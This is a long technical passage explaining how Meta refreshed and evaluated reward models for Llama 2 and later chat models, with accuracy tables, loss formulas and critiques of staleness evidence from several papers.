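Through RLHF-V3, Meta took the answers for rejection sampling only from the previous version, so RLHF-V3 trained only on answers from RLHF-V2. Overall quality kept improving, but some abilities got worse. For example, RLHF-V3 struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues noticed this by reading the model's answers, and they don't report how often the rhymes failed.

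Meta's researchers describe the problem as a kind of forgetting. Rejection sampling can only choose among the answers it is given, so if RLHF-V2 seldom rhymed well, the training data for RLHF-V3 would contain few good rhymes. Because each version restarted from the base model, RLHF-V3 could acquire an ability from earlier versions only through their answers. Restarting protects a policy from accumulated damage, as in Wolf's experiments, but also makes it depend more on its training data.

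In later versions, Meta added the best answers from all earlier versions, including those used for RLHF-V1 and RLHF-V2. Touvron and colleagues say that this considerably improved performance and fixed the problem, but they give no figures. The reward models and the prompts also changed between versions, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the old answers. If the problem arose because good rhymes had dropped out of the data, adding the old answers addresses that cause directly.

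Choosing the best answers from all versions of the chat model also gives a reason to keep old comparisons in the reward model's training data, because it requires comparing scores for old and new answers. Meta doesn't say whether it rescored the old answers or kept their original scores. Scores from different reward models aren't directly comparable, because the ranking loss doesn't fix what any particular score means. Scoring everything with the latest reward model avoids this problem, but only works well if that model can still judge the older answers. A reward model trained only on the newest batch might be unreliable on them.

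*CharacterFlywheel* shows why a developer might still want recent data for the policy. Its researchers started two reinforcement learning runs from the same model, one using prompts from conversations with the latest deployed version and the other using prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test with real users, the run with newer prompts scored 10.6% higher on engagement depth (how much people used the model if they used it at all) and 1.6% higher on engagement breadth (how regularly people used it).

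In both runs, the policy wrote new answers, so the experiment compared only old and new prompts. But a prompt from the middle of a conversation includes the model's earlier replies, and those from older versions may be unlike anything the current model would write. The result doesn't contradict Meta's experience with rhyming, because old answers can preserve abilities that a policy might otherwise lose, even if fresh prompts can help it improve at what it currently does.

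Researchers on the same project included old training data from Llama 3.1, the model they had started from, to maintain performance on standard tests. This only partly worked. By the seventh version, the model scored 50.5% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama 3 model of the same size. Without a run that left out the old data, there's no way to tell how much further the score would have fallen.

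For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model in each of six rounds on all the preference data available at the time, as it had for Llama 2. It trained the policy first on answers that the reward model had selected, and then on human comparisons through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one without using a reward model's scores. For DPO, though, Meta used only the latest batches of comparisons, which came from the best models of the previous rounds.

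Meta's explanation is that recent comparisons are closer to what the policy being trained would write. That matters more for DPO than for a reward model. With DPO, the policy gains little from an old comparison that teaches it to avoid a mistake it no longer makes. A reward model can still use that comparison to learn that the mistake is bad, which is useful if the policy starts making it again. Meta didn't publish a test of DPO with all the batches, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

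For both the Llama 3 reward model and DPO, Meta also kept only the comparisons in which annotators had rated the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". This filter removes many labels that were close to guesses, but it may also change the balance between old and new data. In Llama 2's data, weak preferences became more common as the chat model improved. If the same happened with Llama 3, the filter would have removed a larger share of the recent comparisons than of the early ones, and less of the reward model's training data would have reflected the current policy than the batch sizes suggest.

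## Training the helpfulness and safety reward models

Meta trained two reward models on these mixtures because helpfulness and safety can conflict, which makes it hard for one model to score both. For example, a refusal is usually the best answer to a dangerous request but one of the worst answers to a request for a recipe, so a single reward model would have to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones before it could score a refusal correctly.

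Touvron and colleagues give two examples of the conflict between helpfulness and safety, with scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1. An explanation of how people set up Ponzi schemes scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

Meta tested both finished models on both kinds of comparison. The table shows their accuracy and that of GPT-4, an OpenAI model that Meta asked to choose the better answer. The last two columns show results on public datasets from Anthropic.

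| Model | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model | 63.2% | 62.8% | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Safety reward model | 56.2% | 64.5% | 55.4% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 58.6% | 58.1% | not tested | not tested |

On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model was only 1.7 points more accurate than the helpfulness model. On the helpfulness comparisons, it was 7 points less accurate than the helpfulness model and also less accurate than GPT-4. The training mixtures probably explain much of this imbalance, since helpfulness data made up only 10% of the safety model's mixture.

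Each model did best on its own subject, but this doesn't prove that two models are better than one. Meta published no results for a single model trained on all its comparisons and tested on both helpfulness and safety. Such a model might have ranked answers nearly as well, since the helpfulness model came close to the safety model on safety after training on only a sample of the safety data. For Llama 3, Meta went back to one reward model covering different capabilities.

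Having two reward models makes some updates simpler. If a developer changes its safety guidelines, it can retrain the safety model without changing the helpfulness scores.

### Starting from a chat model

Meta started each reward model from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) of the chat model. It replaced the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number, and kept the rest of the architecture the same. According to Lambert, this new layer is often a small linear one that takes the network's last internal state as input.

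A reward model initialised from a chat model checkpoint has the knowledge that the chat model acquired in pretraining. Touvron and colleagues wanted to avoid a mismatch between the two models' knowledge, which could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations, or invented facts. Suppose the chat model has learned the year of an obscure treaty but the reward model hasn't. If two answers give different years, the reward model can't identify the correct one, so its scores depend on other features, such as how confident each answer sounds. Training the chat model on those scores would encourage confident answers whether or not they were true.

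Shared knowledge can't prevent this entirely. If annotators don't know the year either and choose the more confident answer, the reward model will learn to favor confident answers too. Meta also didn't publish a comparison with reward models that started from a different network.

The chat model changes between reward model updates, so the developer has to choose which checkpoint to start from each time. Touvron and colleagues don't specify whether each new reward model started from the latest chat model or an earlier one. The choice probably had little effect on the reward models' factual knowledge, because every RLHF version started from the same base model. It would have mattered more if Meta had switched to a new base model, since a reward model built on the old one would lack whatever the new one had learned.

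There is some evidence that shared pretraining isn't enough. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train one chat model, the Allen Institute for AI's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, against 17 reward models. Decent reward models from the same line of development gave similar results, even though their scores on a reward model benchmark ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Results fell significantly when the reward model came from Meta's fine-tuned version of Llama, even if it had a high benchmark score. They also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO.

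This suggests starting a refreshed reward model from a checkpoint close to the current policy. But Malik and colleagues compared models that two organisations had fine-tuned separately. Successive versions of Llama 2-Chat had much more in common, so starting from an older checkpoint may have made Meta's reward models only slightly worse.

For Llama 3, Meta started the reward model from the pretrained network, before any chat training. The reward model loses any benefit chat training might have provided, but every refresh can start from the same network, which makes differences between versions easier to trace to the data.

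### Using the strength of each preference

The basic ranking loss treats a strong preference and a near tie alike. Meta's annotators had rated how much better each chosen answer was, so Meta added a margin, m, that depends on the rating:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m )

The margin is the extra gap in scores that a pair needs to reach the same loss as before. Meta tried two settings:

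| Annotator's rating | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 |

If the chosen answer in a pair rated "significantly better" scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss without a margin is 0.31. The small margin cancels that one-point lead and raises the loss to 0.69, the same as for a tie without a margin. The large margin raises the loss to 2.13, and training pushes the two scores apart more than three times as hard as with no margin. The gap would have to grow to four points to bring the loss with the large margin down to 0.31.

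The margin had a small effect on accuracy. On Meta's helpfulness test, the reward model was 62.5% accurate without a margin, 63.0% with the small one and 62.9% with the large one. The large margin helped most where preferences were strong. It raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but slightly lowered it on near ties.

Touvron and colleagues report one figure for each setting, without error bars. With 10,000 test comparisons, an accuracy of 63% would be uncertain by about one percentage point. Testing all three models on the same pairs makes the differences between them less uncertain, but a difference of 0.1 points is still too small to show which margin is better.

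The small gain makes sense because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. A network can satisfy the margin partly by scaling up its scores, which widens the gaps without changing the order of any pair.

With a margin, the scores did become more extreme, tending to split into a high group and a low group. The split was sharper with the large margin. This affects the policy's training because PPO uses the size of the scores as well as their order. If most acceptable answers score close to the maximum, the policy has little to gain from making an acceptable answer very good. Touvron and colleagues warn that PPO can be sensitive to such changes and recommend further work on calibrating the scores.

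The margin could also make scores change from one refresh to the next. Near ties, which have a margin of zero, became more common in later batches, so training on later data would do less to spread out a reward model's scores, even with the same loss.

Later researchers have criticised the method and tried alternatives. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) calls such changes to the loss ad hoc, because developers choose the margins by hand without a model of how people give ratings to justify them. It recommends ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, which learns all its parameters from the data. It also describes a simpler alternative from the HelpSteer2 project, which multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the strength of the preference. This gives strong preferences more weight without adding a margin.

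*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tested a margin that varies continuously with an estimate of preference strength. Adding it to all the data improved the reward model, but on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, the margin alone helped only slightly. The paper attributes this to the differences already being large.

Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. Filtering the Llama 3 comparisons may also have made the margin less useful, since only two strengths of preference were left to distinguish.

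### Recognising unsafe answers

Meta added an auxiliary loss (a second term in the training objective) based on the annotators' safety labels, so that the safety reward model would learn whether an answer was safe as well as which of two answers was safer.

Touvron and colleagues don't give a formula. A common choice for this kind of label would be −log σ(r) for a safe answer and −log(1 − σ(r)) for an unsafe one, which pushes the scores of safe answers above zero and those of unsafe answers below it. This fits the test they report, in which an answer counts as unsafe if its raw score is negative (below 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale).

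| | Without auxiliary loss | With auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers recognised | 73.0% | 90.4% |
| Ranking accuracy, all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Ranking accuracy, only the chosen answer safe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Ranking accuracy, both answers safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Ranking accuracy, both answers unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |

The model missed 96 of every 1,000 unsafe answers, down from 270, a much larger improvement than the margin produced. Its rankings improved only slightly.

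The share of unsafe answers recognised can be misleading on its own, since a model that scored every answer below zero would recognise all of them. Touvron and colleagues don't report how many safe answers also scored below zero in this test. A reward model that often scored safe answers below zero would encourage needless refusals.

### Settings for repeated training

Meta trained each reward model for one epoch, a single pass through the training data, because longer training had led to over-fitting in earlier experiments. Each step used 512 pairs. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest model and 10⁻⁵ for the others. These peaks were one quarter and one half, respectively, of the rate Meta used for supervised fine-tuning. The rate rose during the first 3% of steps, or the first five steps if that was longer, and then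 fell gradually to a tenth of its peak.

At 512 pairs per step, the first weekly batch would have supplied about 11 training steps and the last about 487. All of Meta's comparisons together would have supplied about 2,770, before adding the open-source data or removing the pairs kept for testing. In a run as short as the first batch, 3% of the steps would be less than one step, so the five-step minimum for learning-rate warm-up would take up almost half the training.

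These settings make it more natural to restart the reward model at each refresh than to continue training the previous one. If Meta had continued training the same model each week on all the data so far, the final model would have trained on the first week's comparisons 14 times, risking over-fitting. Meta would also have had to raise the learning rate again after each run had lowered it.

A single epoch isn't always best. Of the 18 best models in one comparison by Malik and colleagues, eight had trained for two epochs, and longer training didn't necessarily make a reward model worse for PPO. Wolf and colleagues used five epochs, but their first-round reward models had only 1,000 comparisons to learn from. The best number of epochs depends on the data, so a developer whose dataset has grown many times larger should check it again. But changing it during a refresh makes it harder to tell whether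 a difference between the old and new reward models comes from the fresh comparisons or the longer training.

For Llama 3, Meta also averaged the parameters of models, including reward models, from experiments with different data or settings. This makes a refresh depend less on how any one training run turns out.

### Why scores from different versions aren't comparable

Two reward models can predict the same preference for every pair of answers to the same prompt and still give very different scores, because adding a constant to every score changes no predicted preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that this holds even if the constant is different for every prompt.

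For example, suppose an older reward model scores two answers to one prompt at 2 and 1, and two answers to another prompt at 0 and −1. The refreshed model scores the first pair at −1 and −2, and the second pair at 3 and 2. Both models rank each pair the same way, with an implied preference of about 73% for the first answer. But the older model scores the first prompt's answers higher than the second's, while the refreshed model does the opposite. The ranking loss is the same for both sets of scores.

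In practice, scores aren't completely arbitrary, because the same network has to score every prompt. That may be why Meta found that its scores rose with people's ratings of individual answers. Although this shows that one model's scores are informative, the next model's scores may still be on a different scale.

A refresh can also change the typical gap between scores if the new data contain more near ties or the developer changes the margin, though accuracy might hardly change. Sun and Shen (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so any transformation of its scores that keeps their order is acceptable. The ranking loss is stricter because the gap also determines how strong a preference the model predicts. Doubling a one-point gap raises the predicted probability that the higher-scoring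 response is preferred from 73% to 88%.

A higher average score after a refresh is therefore not evidence that the chat model has improved. To compare two chat models, a developer should score both with the same reward model. The developer should also recheck any fixed cut-off, such as "reject anything below 2", after every refresh. The safety model is a partial exception because its auxiliary loss gives a score of zero roughly the same meaning in each version, as long as annotators keep the same definition of "unsafe".

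Neither kind of change affects picking the best of several answers to one prompt, because that uses only their order. PPO is more sensitive. If all the gaps between scores doubled and the developer changed nothing else, the KL penalty would be half as strong relative to the reward.

Wolf and colleagues standardised the scores before comparing reward models, so that models that would rank policies in the same order counted as equal. A simple way to standardise is to subtract the average score and divide by the spread. Using one average for all prompts corrects a shift that affects every prompt equally, but not shifts that differ between prompts. In the example above, both models average 0.5, so subtracting that would leave the disagreement in place. Subtracting each prompt's own average would make the two models' scores match exactly.

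## Testing whether a reward model has gone stale

Touvron and colleagues claim that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without new comparisons, but they publish no measurements of this decline and no experiment in which a reward model went without fresh data. They attribute the decline to "hyper-specialization" and cite one paper from 2020, whose first author, Thomas Scialom, later helped lead the Llama 2 project.

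### The research that Meta cited

The citation is to *ColdGANs* by Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), which studies generative adversarial networks (GANs) rather than reward models trained on human preferences. In a GAN for text, a generator produces text, a discriminator estimates the probability that a person wrote it, and the generator is trained to raise that estimate. The discriminator serves much the same function as a reward model, so it could go stale for the same reason.

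The researchers trained a generator to summarise news articles and sampled from it at three temperatures. At temperature 0 it always chose the most likely next word, at 1 it sampled words according to its predicted probabilities, and at infinity it chose words at random. They then trained four discriminators to distinguish generated summaries from human-written ones, one for each temperature and a fourth on all three. They also tested the discriminators on summaries from a copy of the generator saved one epoch earlier. The table shows the average probability each discriminator gave that a human wrote the summary, so a good discriminator should give high probabilities in the first column and low ones in the others.

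| Training summaries | Human | Temp. 0 | Temp. 1 | Random words | Earlier copy, temp. 0 | Earlier copy, temp. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Random words | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The discriminator trained at temperature 1 scored the generator's temperature-0 summaries almost as human (0.76) as real human ones (0.79). Only the sampling had changed, not the generator's parameters, so this is strong evidence that the discriminator had specialised. Training on all three temperatures mostly fixed the problem but made the discriminator somewhat worse at recognising human text. Meta also varied the temperature when it collected comparisons, which may have protected its reward models in the same way.

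The earlier copy of the generator is the closest thing in the experiment to a changed chat model, and its effect was much smaller. At temperature 1, the probability rose only from 0.23 to 0.31. The discriminator had also trained on the newer generator and was judging the older one, which is the reverse of a stale reward model judging a newer chat model.

Scialom and colleagues responded by replacing 1% of the discriminator's training examples with older samples. That made little difference to the finished generator, whose summaries scored 16.86 on BLEU-4 with the older samples and 16.72 without them. BLEU-4 measures the word sequences a text shares with a human reference.

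The citation therefore supports the general idea that a model can score text badly if its training data lacked that kind of text, but it doesn't show how fast a reward model loses accuracy as a chat model improves. Discriminators probably specialise more than reward models, because they can detect machine-written text from any quirk of the generator, and those quirks change easily.

A second paper by the same five researchers, *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020), comes closer to testing a refresh. They retrained a discriminator and measured the effect on the summaries it helped to produce. Meta cites this paper too, but as a precedent for training on top-ranked answers.

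In that system, the generator's parameters never changed. As the generator wrote, the discriminator re-ranked the most promising partial summaries and favoured those that looked human-written. This made the finished summaries different from those the discriminator had trained on, so the researchers retrained it on the new ones.

With the original discriminator, summaries of news articles averaged 29.75 tokens longer than human-written ones. Retraining cut the difference to 16.81 tokens. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human reference, rose from 42.90 to 44.05. The generator alone scored about 43, so only the retrained discriminator helped on this measure.

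Retraining mattered more when the search relied heavily on the discriminator. In preliminary tests with a smaller generator, the BLEU-1 score, which counts shared single words, was 27.70 without a discriminator. When the researchers gave the discriminator ten times its initial weight, the score fell to 24.26 with the original discriminator but only to 27.47 with the retrained one.

These results suggest that retraining a scoring model can improve the output it helps produce. But the researchers measured only the quality of the summaries, not how accurately the original discriminator judged the new summaries before retraining, so the results don't show how stale it had become.

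### What Meta's accuracy figures measure

Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on the growing collection of weekly batches of preference data and charted their accuracy against the amount of training data. Accuracy generally rose with more data and with larger models.

Each step along the chart adds newer data but also enlarges the training set, so the chart doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data on a reward model's accuracy. Meta had about 640,000 comparisons of its own by week 10 and about 1.42 million by week 14. A reward model trained on the larger set would probably do better even if the chat model had never changed.

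Meta could have separated the effect of more data from the effect of newer data using comparisons it already had. It could have trained one reward model on the 640,000 comparisons from the first ten weeks and another on 640,000 drawn at random from all 14 weeks, then tested both on week 14. Both models would have had the same amount of data, so any difference in accuracy would have come from the weeks the data covered.

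#### Why pooled test sets hide staleness

Meta held out 1,000 examples from each batch for testing, then pooled them into one helpfulness test set and one safety test set. The pooled sets measure overall accuracy well but staleness poorly.

If every batch were the same size, the last week's batch would make up only one-fourteenth of the pool. If a reward model lost ten points of accuracy on that batch and none on the others, its pooled accuracy would fall by only 0.7 points. With 14,000 test pairs, the margin of error is about 0.8 points, so the loss would be hard to tell from chance. On the 1,000 pairs from the last batch alone, the margin is about three points, and a ten-point loss would be obvious.

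The pool is therefore least useful for measuring how well the reward model judges the newest chat model, the thing that matters most before a new round of training.

#### Why accuracy can fall without staleness

Testing one reward model on each batch separately would be better, but its accuracy could still fall because later batches contained more near ties. Meta's final helpfulness reward model ranked 80.7% of pairs correctly when annotators called the chosen answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they called it negligibly better or were unsure.

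The table combines Meta's measured accuracies with two invented sets of shares for the four ratings.

| Annotator's rating | Measured accuracy | Share in early batch | Share in late batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 30% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 25% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 20% | 30% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 20% | 35% |
| Overall accuracy | | 67.6% | 62.4% |

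Overall accuracy falls by 5.2 points, although the reward model's accuracy at each level is unchanged. The effect would be larger for safety. Meta's safety reward model was 94.3% accurate on the clearest pairs, 76.3% and 65.7% on the next two levels, and 55.3% on the near ties. The same change in shares would lower its overall accuracy from 75.4% to 67.6%.

Reporting accuracy separately for each rating removes much of this effect. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the clearest pairs matters most for improving the chat model, so a developer might want to track it anyway. But these pairs can become scarce. If only 10% of a 1,000-pair test set has the top rating, accuracy on those 100 pairs has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. New annotators may also use the ratings differently, so "slightly better" might not mean the same thing in week 14 as in week 1.

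### Scoring every version on every batch

A better test is to save every version of the reward model and score each one on held-out comparisons from every batch. The results form a grid with a row for each version and a column for each batch.

Each column compares all versions of the reward model on the same pairs. The accuracy gap is the refreshed model's accuracy on a new batch minus the older model's accuracy on that batch. Comparing scores along a row is less informative because the batches may differ in difficulty.

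The grid needs no labels beyond the held-out ones. For Llama 2, testing 14 versions on 14 batches would have given 196 results. With 1,000 pairs per batch, that would have meant scoring 196,000 pairs, which takes little compute compared with training a chat model.

A test set of 1,000 pairs is large enough to detect a gap of this size. Suppose only the refreshed model is right on 200 pairs, and only the older one is right on 80. The refreshed model's accuracy is then 12 points higher, with a margin of error of about three points. Detecting a two-point gap would require a much larger test set.

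The developer should set the test pairs aside before training and keep all the turns of a conversation in either the training set or the test set. Consecutive turns share most of their text, so training a reward model on one turn inflates its score on the next. Holding out all the work of a few annotators would also show whether the refreshed model has learned preferences that apply to other people or just the tastes of the annotators it trained on.

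Near ties also narrow the gap, because annotators have to guess and neither model can predict a guess. Suppose a refreshed model is 20 points more accurate than the old one on pairs where annotators had a real preference, and no better on guesses. The gap would be 16 points if 20% of the labels were guesses and 13 points if 35% were. A shrinking gap could mean that the reward model is going stale more slowly, or that the labels have become less informative.

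The gap still reflects newer prompts and annotators as well as the newer chat model. That may not matter when deciding whether to retrain the reward model, because the developer wants one that works on current data, whatever made the old one worse.

### Meta's grid for its social chat models

Meta published a grid of this kind in the paper *CharacterFlywheel* in March 2026, almost three years after Llama 2. The paper covers models built on Llama 3.1 for social conversation, which people use to create and talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web.

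The reward models started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and used the basic ranking loss, without Llama 2's margin. Annotators compared replies mainly by how engaging they were. In static annotation, they read an existing conversation and compared possible replies to its last message. In interactive annotation, they chatted with a character and compared its possible replies at each turn.

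The grid has four reward models and four batches, all dated between September and December 2024. Each reward model had trained on all the data up to and including the batch with its own date. These are the accuracies for static chats:

| Reward model | Sept. 23 batch | Oct. 18 batch | Nov. 18 batch | Dec. 29 batch | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
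| October 18 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% | 67.2% |
| November 18 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% | 72.0% |
| December 29 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 74.6% |

The corresponding results for interactive chats are lower throughout:

| Reward model | Sept. 23 batch | Oct. 18 batch | Nov. 18 batch | Dec. 29 batch | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% | 57.3% |
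| October 18 | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% | 62.7% |
| November 18 | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 63.2% |
| December 29 | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% | 65.0% |

Comparing each refreshed model with the one before it gives six accuracy gaps:

| New batch | Static: previous model | Static: refreshed model | Gap | Interactive: previous model | Interactive: refreshed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
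| October 18 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 14.9 points | 50.3% | 64.4% | 14.1 points |
| November 18 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 16.8 points | 51.0% | 62.8% | 11.8 points |
| December 29 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 12.3 points | 54.6% | 66.9% | 12.3 points |

On the October and November interactive chats, the previous reward model was hardly better than guessing. On static chats, its advantage over guessing was only about a quarter to a half of the refreshed model's.

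The last column of the static grid also shows how pooling the batches hides this. The December model beat the November model by 12.3 points on the newest batch but by only 2.6 points on all the data together.

#### Ageing or different batches

The September reward model's accuracy dropped sharply and then levelled off, rather than continuing to fall as the chat model kept changing. On static chats, it fell from 72.5% on its own batch to 57.2% on the next, then scored 55.8% and 57.5% on later batches. On interactive chats, it dropped to about 50% and stayed there.

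Averaging the static results by how many batches ahead the test data was shows a similar pattern. Reward models averaged 72.8% on their newest training batch, 58.3% on the next batch and 55.7% on the one after that. There is only one result for three batches ahead, 57.5%. Nearly all the drop came between the newest training batch and the next one.

One explanation is that the reward models quickly lost most of the accuracy they could lose. Preferences that hold for any chat model might keep accuracy a little above 50% indefinitely. *CharacterFlywheel* leans towards a second explanation, that the batches contain relatively distinct preference patterns.

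The time between batches isn't enough to tell whether a reward model has gone stale. The batches are 25, 31 and 41 days apart, and Meta released one new chat model in each interval. The gap on static chats was smallest for the longest interval, but three intervals are too few to establish a trend.

The product also changed. The version released on September 11 could draw pictures when users asked for them, and the next version, released on September 30, offered pictures unprompted much more often. If conversations with pictures were much more common from October onwards, the September reward model would have done badly on all the later batches without getting steadily worse. Meta also changed some of the questions it asked annotators as it added features and found new faults.

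The compared replies didn't always come from the newest chat model. Meta took some from a pool of models and produced others by prompting a model to rewrite a reply. A change in the pool or the rewriting prompts could make a new batch differ from the reward model's training data, even if the deployed chat model had stayed the same.

A developer could test these explanations by training a reward model on the December batch alone and scoring it on the September batch. If it did about as badly as the September model did on the December batch, the difference between the batches would have little to do with age. Meta's grid doesn't include this comparison, because every later reward model was also trained on the earlier batches.

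Later reward models kept their accuracy on the older static batches but hardly improved on it. Training on three more batches raised accuracy on the September static chats by only 1.7 points. More data alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gaps, because it should have improved accuracy more on old conversations too. Most of the benefit was specific to the batch that Meta had just added.

#### Whether the test pairs were really held out

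The gaps are meaningful only if the refreshed models hadn't trained on the test pairs. *CharacterFlywheel* describes strict separation for the conversations used to compare chat models, but doesn't explain how Meta chose the test pairs for the reward model grid.

On static chats, every reward model scored between 71.5% and 75.4% on the batches in its training data, and between 55.5% and 61.9% on the others. On interactive chats, the ranges were 60.8% to 66.9% and 50.0% to 54.6%. Real differences between batches would produce this gap, but so would training data that included test pairs or other turns from the same conversations.

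Another experiment in *CharacterFlywheel* gives a rough idea of what to expect from held-out pairs. Three annotators judged each pair of replies to real users, and the researchers split the pairs between training and testing. They scored reward models on two versions of the test set. One used a randomly chosen annotator's label for each pair, and the other kept only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed.

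The best ordinary reward model scored 60.2% with single labels and 71.0% on the unanimous pairs. Accuracies of 72% to 75% on the static batches in the grid would therefore be surprisingly high for held-out data if each pair had one label, but about right if Meta had kept only the unanimous pairs. The two sets of data may also have differed in other ways, so these accuracies are a reason to check the split rather than evidence that something went wrong.

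The same experiment shows how noisy labels can make an improvement look smaller. With one label per pair, a baseline without the new training scored 59.0%, and training appeared to add only 1.2 points. On the unanimous pairs, the baseline scored 66.8% and training added 4.1 points. A developer testing for staleness could therefore learn more by having three people judge each test pair than by collecting three times as many pairs with one label each. Unanimous pairs are easier than average, though, so accuracy on them overstates how well the reward model does on everyday comparisons.

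Leakage can't have affected some comparisons in the grid, however Meta split the data, because neither reward model had trained on the batch used to test them. On the December batch, the November model beat the October model by 6.4 points on static chats (61.9% against 55.5%) and by 2.5 points on interactive ones. On the November batch, the October model did no better than the September model on static chats (55.7% against 55.8%) and beat it by one point on interactive ones.

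One more refresh sometimes helped on data that neither model had seen, and sometimes had little effect. These differences don't measure the full benefit of a refresh, since neither model had trained on the newest batch. But they are the firmest evidence in the grid that more recent data can help, and they are much smaller than the headline gaps of 12 to 17 points. Until someone repeats the test with a clearly described split, it's safest to treat those gaps as upper estimates.

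These results also don't apply directly to Llama 2. Tastes in social conversation may change faster than judgements of helpfulness, especially when a product keeps adding features. The grid makes Meta's original claim more plausible, but the size of the drop in 2023 remains unknown.

### Watching accuracy fall as the policy trains

Production data can't easily show whether changes in the chat model alone can make a reward model stale, because so much else changes at the same time. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) isolated that cause better in an experiment with simulated labels. In *D2PO*, they kept a reward model fixed and repeatedly measured its accuracy while a policy trained against it.

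The experiments mostly used small language models and tasks with a known scoring rule. In one task, the policy wrote about 50 words and earned a point for each of 30 common words it included. In another, it earned points for using many different nouns. A third task rewarded text to which a larger language model assigned high probability and a smaller one assigned low probability. In the last, the policy solved arithmetic expressions step by step and lost points for departing from the correct working.

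The researchers trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons labelled by the true scoring rule. The policy then repeatedly produced two answers to a prompt, the reward model chose between them, and the policy trained on that choice with DPO. At intervals, the researchers took new pairs from the current policy and checked how often the reward model agreed with that rule, excluding exact ties.

On most tasks, accuracy fell as training went on, and the fall was especially clear on the common words and arithmetic tasks. At some points accuracy was about 50%, so the policy was learning from labels no better than random.

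Singhal and colleagues also tried refreshing the reward model during training. The refreshed model began with 1,600 comparisons and received between 1,000 and 4,000 new ones from the changing policy, depending on the task. Its accuracy stayed above chance and sometimes improved. It had at most about a ninth as much data as the fixed model, which suggests that recent comparisons can be far more useful than many old ones. However, the fixed model scored answers from a different training run, so the two models' accuracies are only roughly comparable.

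In a more realistic test, the policy was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answering ordinary chat prompts, and another reward model, Eurus, supplied the labels in place of people. Refreshing the reward model improved its accuracy early in training, but by less than in the simpler tasks. A drop to 50% accuracy may therefore be typical of narrow tasks in which the policy can change its answers drastically, and not of chat.

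Simulated labels rule out several explanations for a drop in the reward model's accuracy that remain possible for *CharacterFlywheel*. The labeling rule stays the same, there are no new annotators or revised guidelines, and the prompts come from the same source throughout. If accuracy falls, the cause must be in the policy's answers.

Even then, the answers can lower accuracy in two ways. They may become unlike those the reward model was trained on, which is staleness, or the two answers in each pair may become harder to tell apart. Early in the common-words task, one answer might contain three of the words and the other eight. Once the policy has improved, one might contain 20 and the other 21. Removing exact ties doesn't remove these close pairs, so a fixed reward model could lose accuracy even if it scored each new answer as reliably as the old ones.

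When the true scores are known, this is easy to check by comparing accuracy on pairs with the same score difference. If a fixed reward model correctly ranks 80% of pairs that differ by five points at the beginning of training and 60% at the end, the drop in accuracy can't be due to the pairs getting closer in score. Human preferences have no exact scores, so the nearest substitute is the annotators' rating of how much better one answer is than the other.

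## Using the refreshed scores and checking the result

Meta used each refreshed reward model to train the next chat model and then to help evaluate it. An error in the scores could therefore distort both the training and the evaluation, so Meta also ran checks that relied less on its own reward models.

### From RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5

Each new version began with rejection sampling, using new answers from the most recent chat model and scores from the best reward model at the time. Touvron and colleagues estimated the possible gain by plotting the highest and median scores among up to 100 answers. The highest score rose with the number of answers, while the median stayed flat. But both curves use the reward model's own scores, so part of the gap comes from answers that scored highest only because the reward model overrated them.

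The sampling temperature also mattered, because more varied answers give a better chance of a high score. For a chat model already trained with reinforcement learning, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 answers was between 1.2 and 1.3. The best value changed as the model changed, so Meta had to keep readjusting it.

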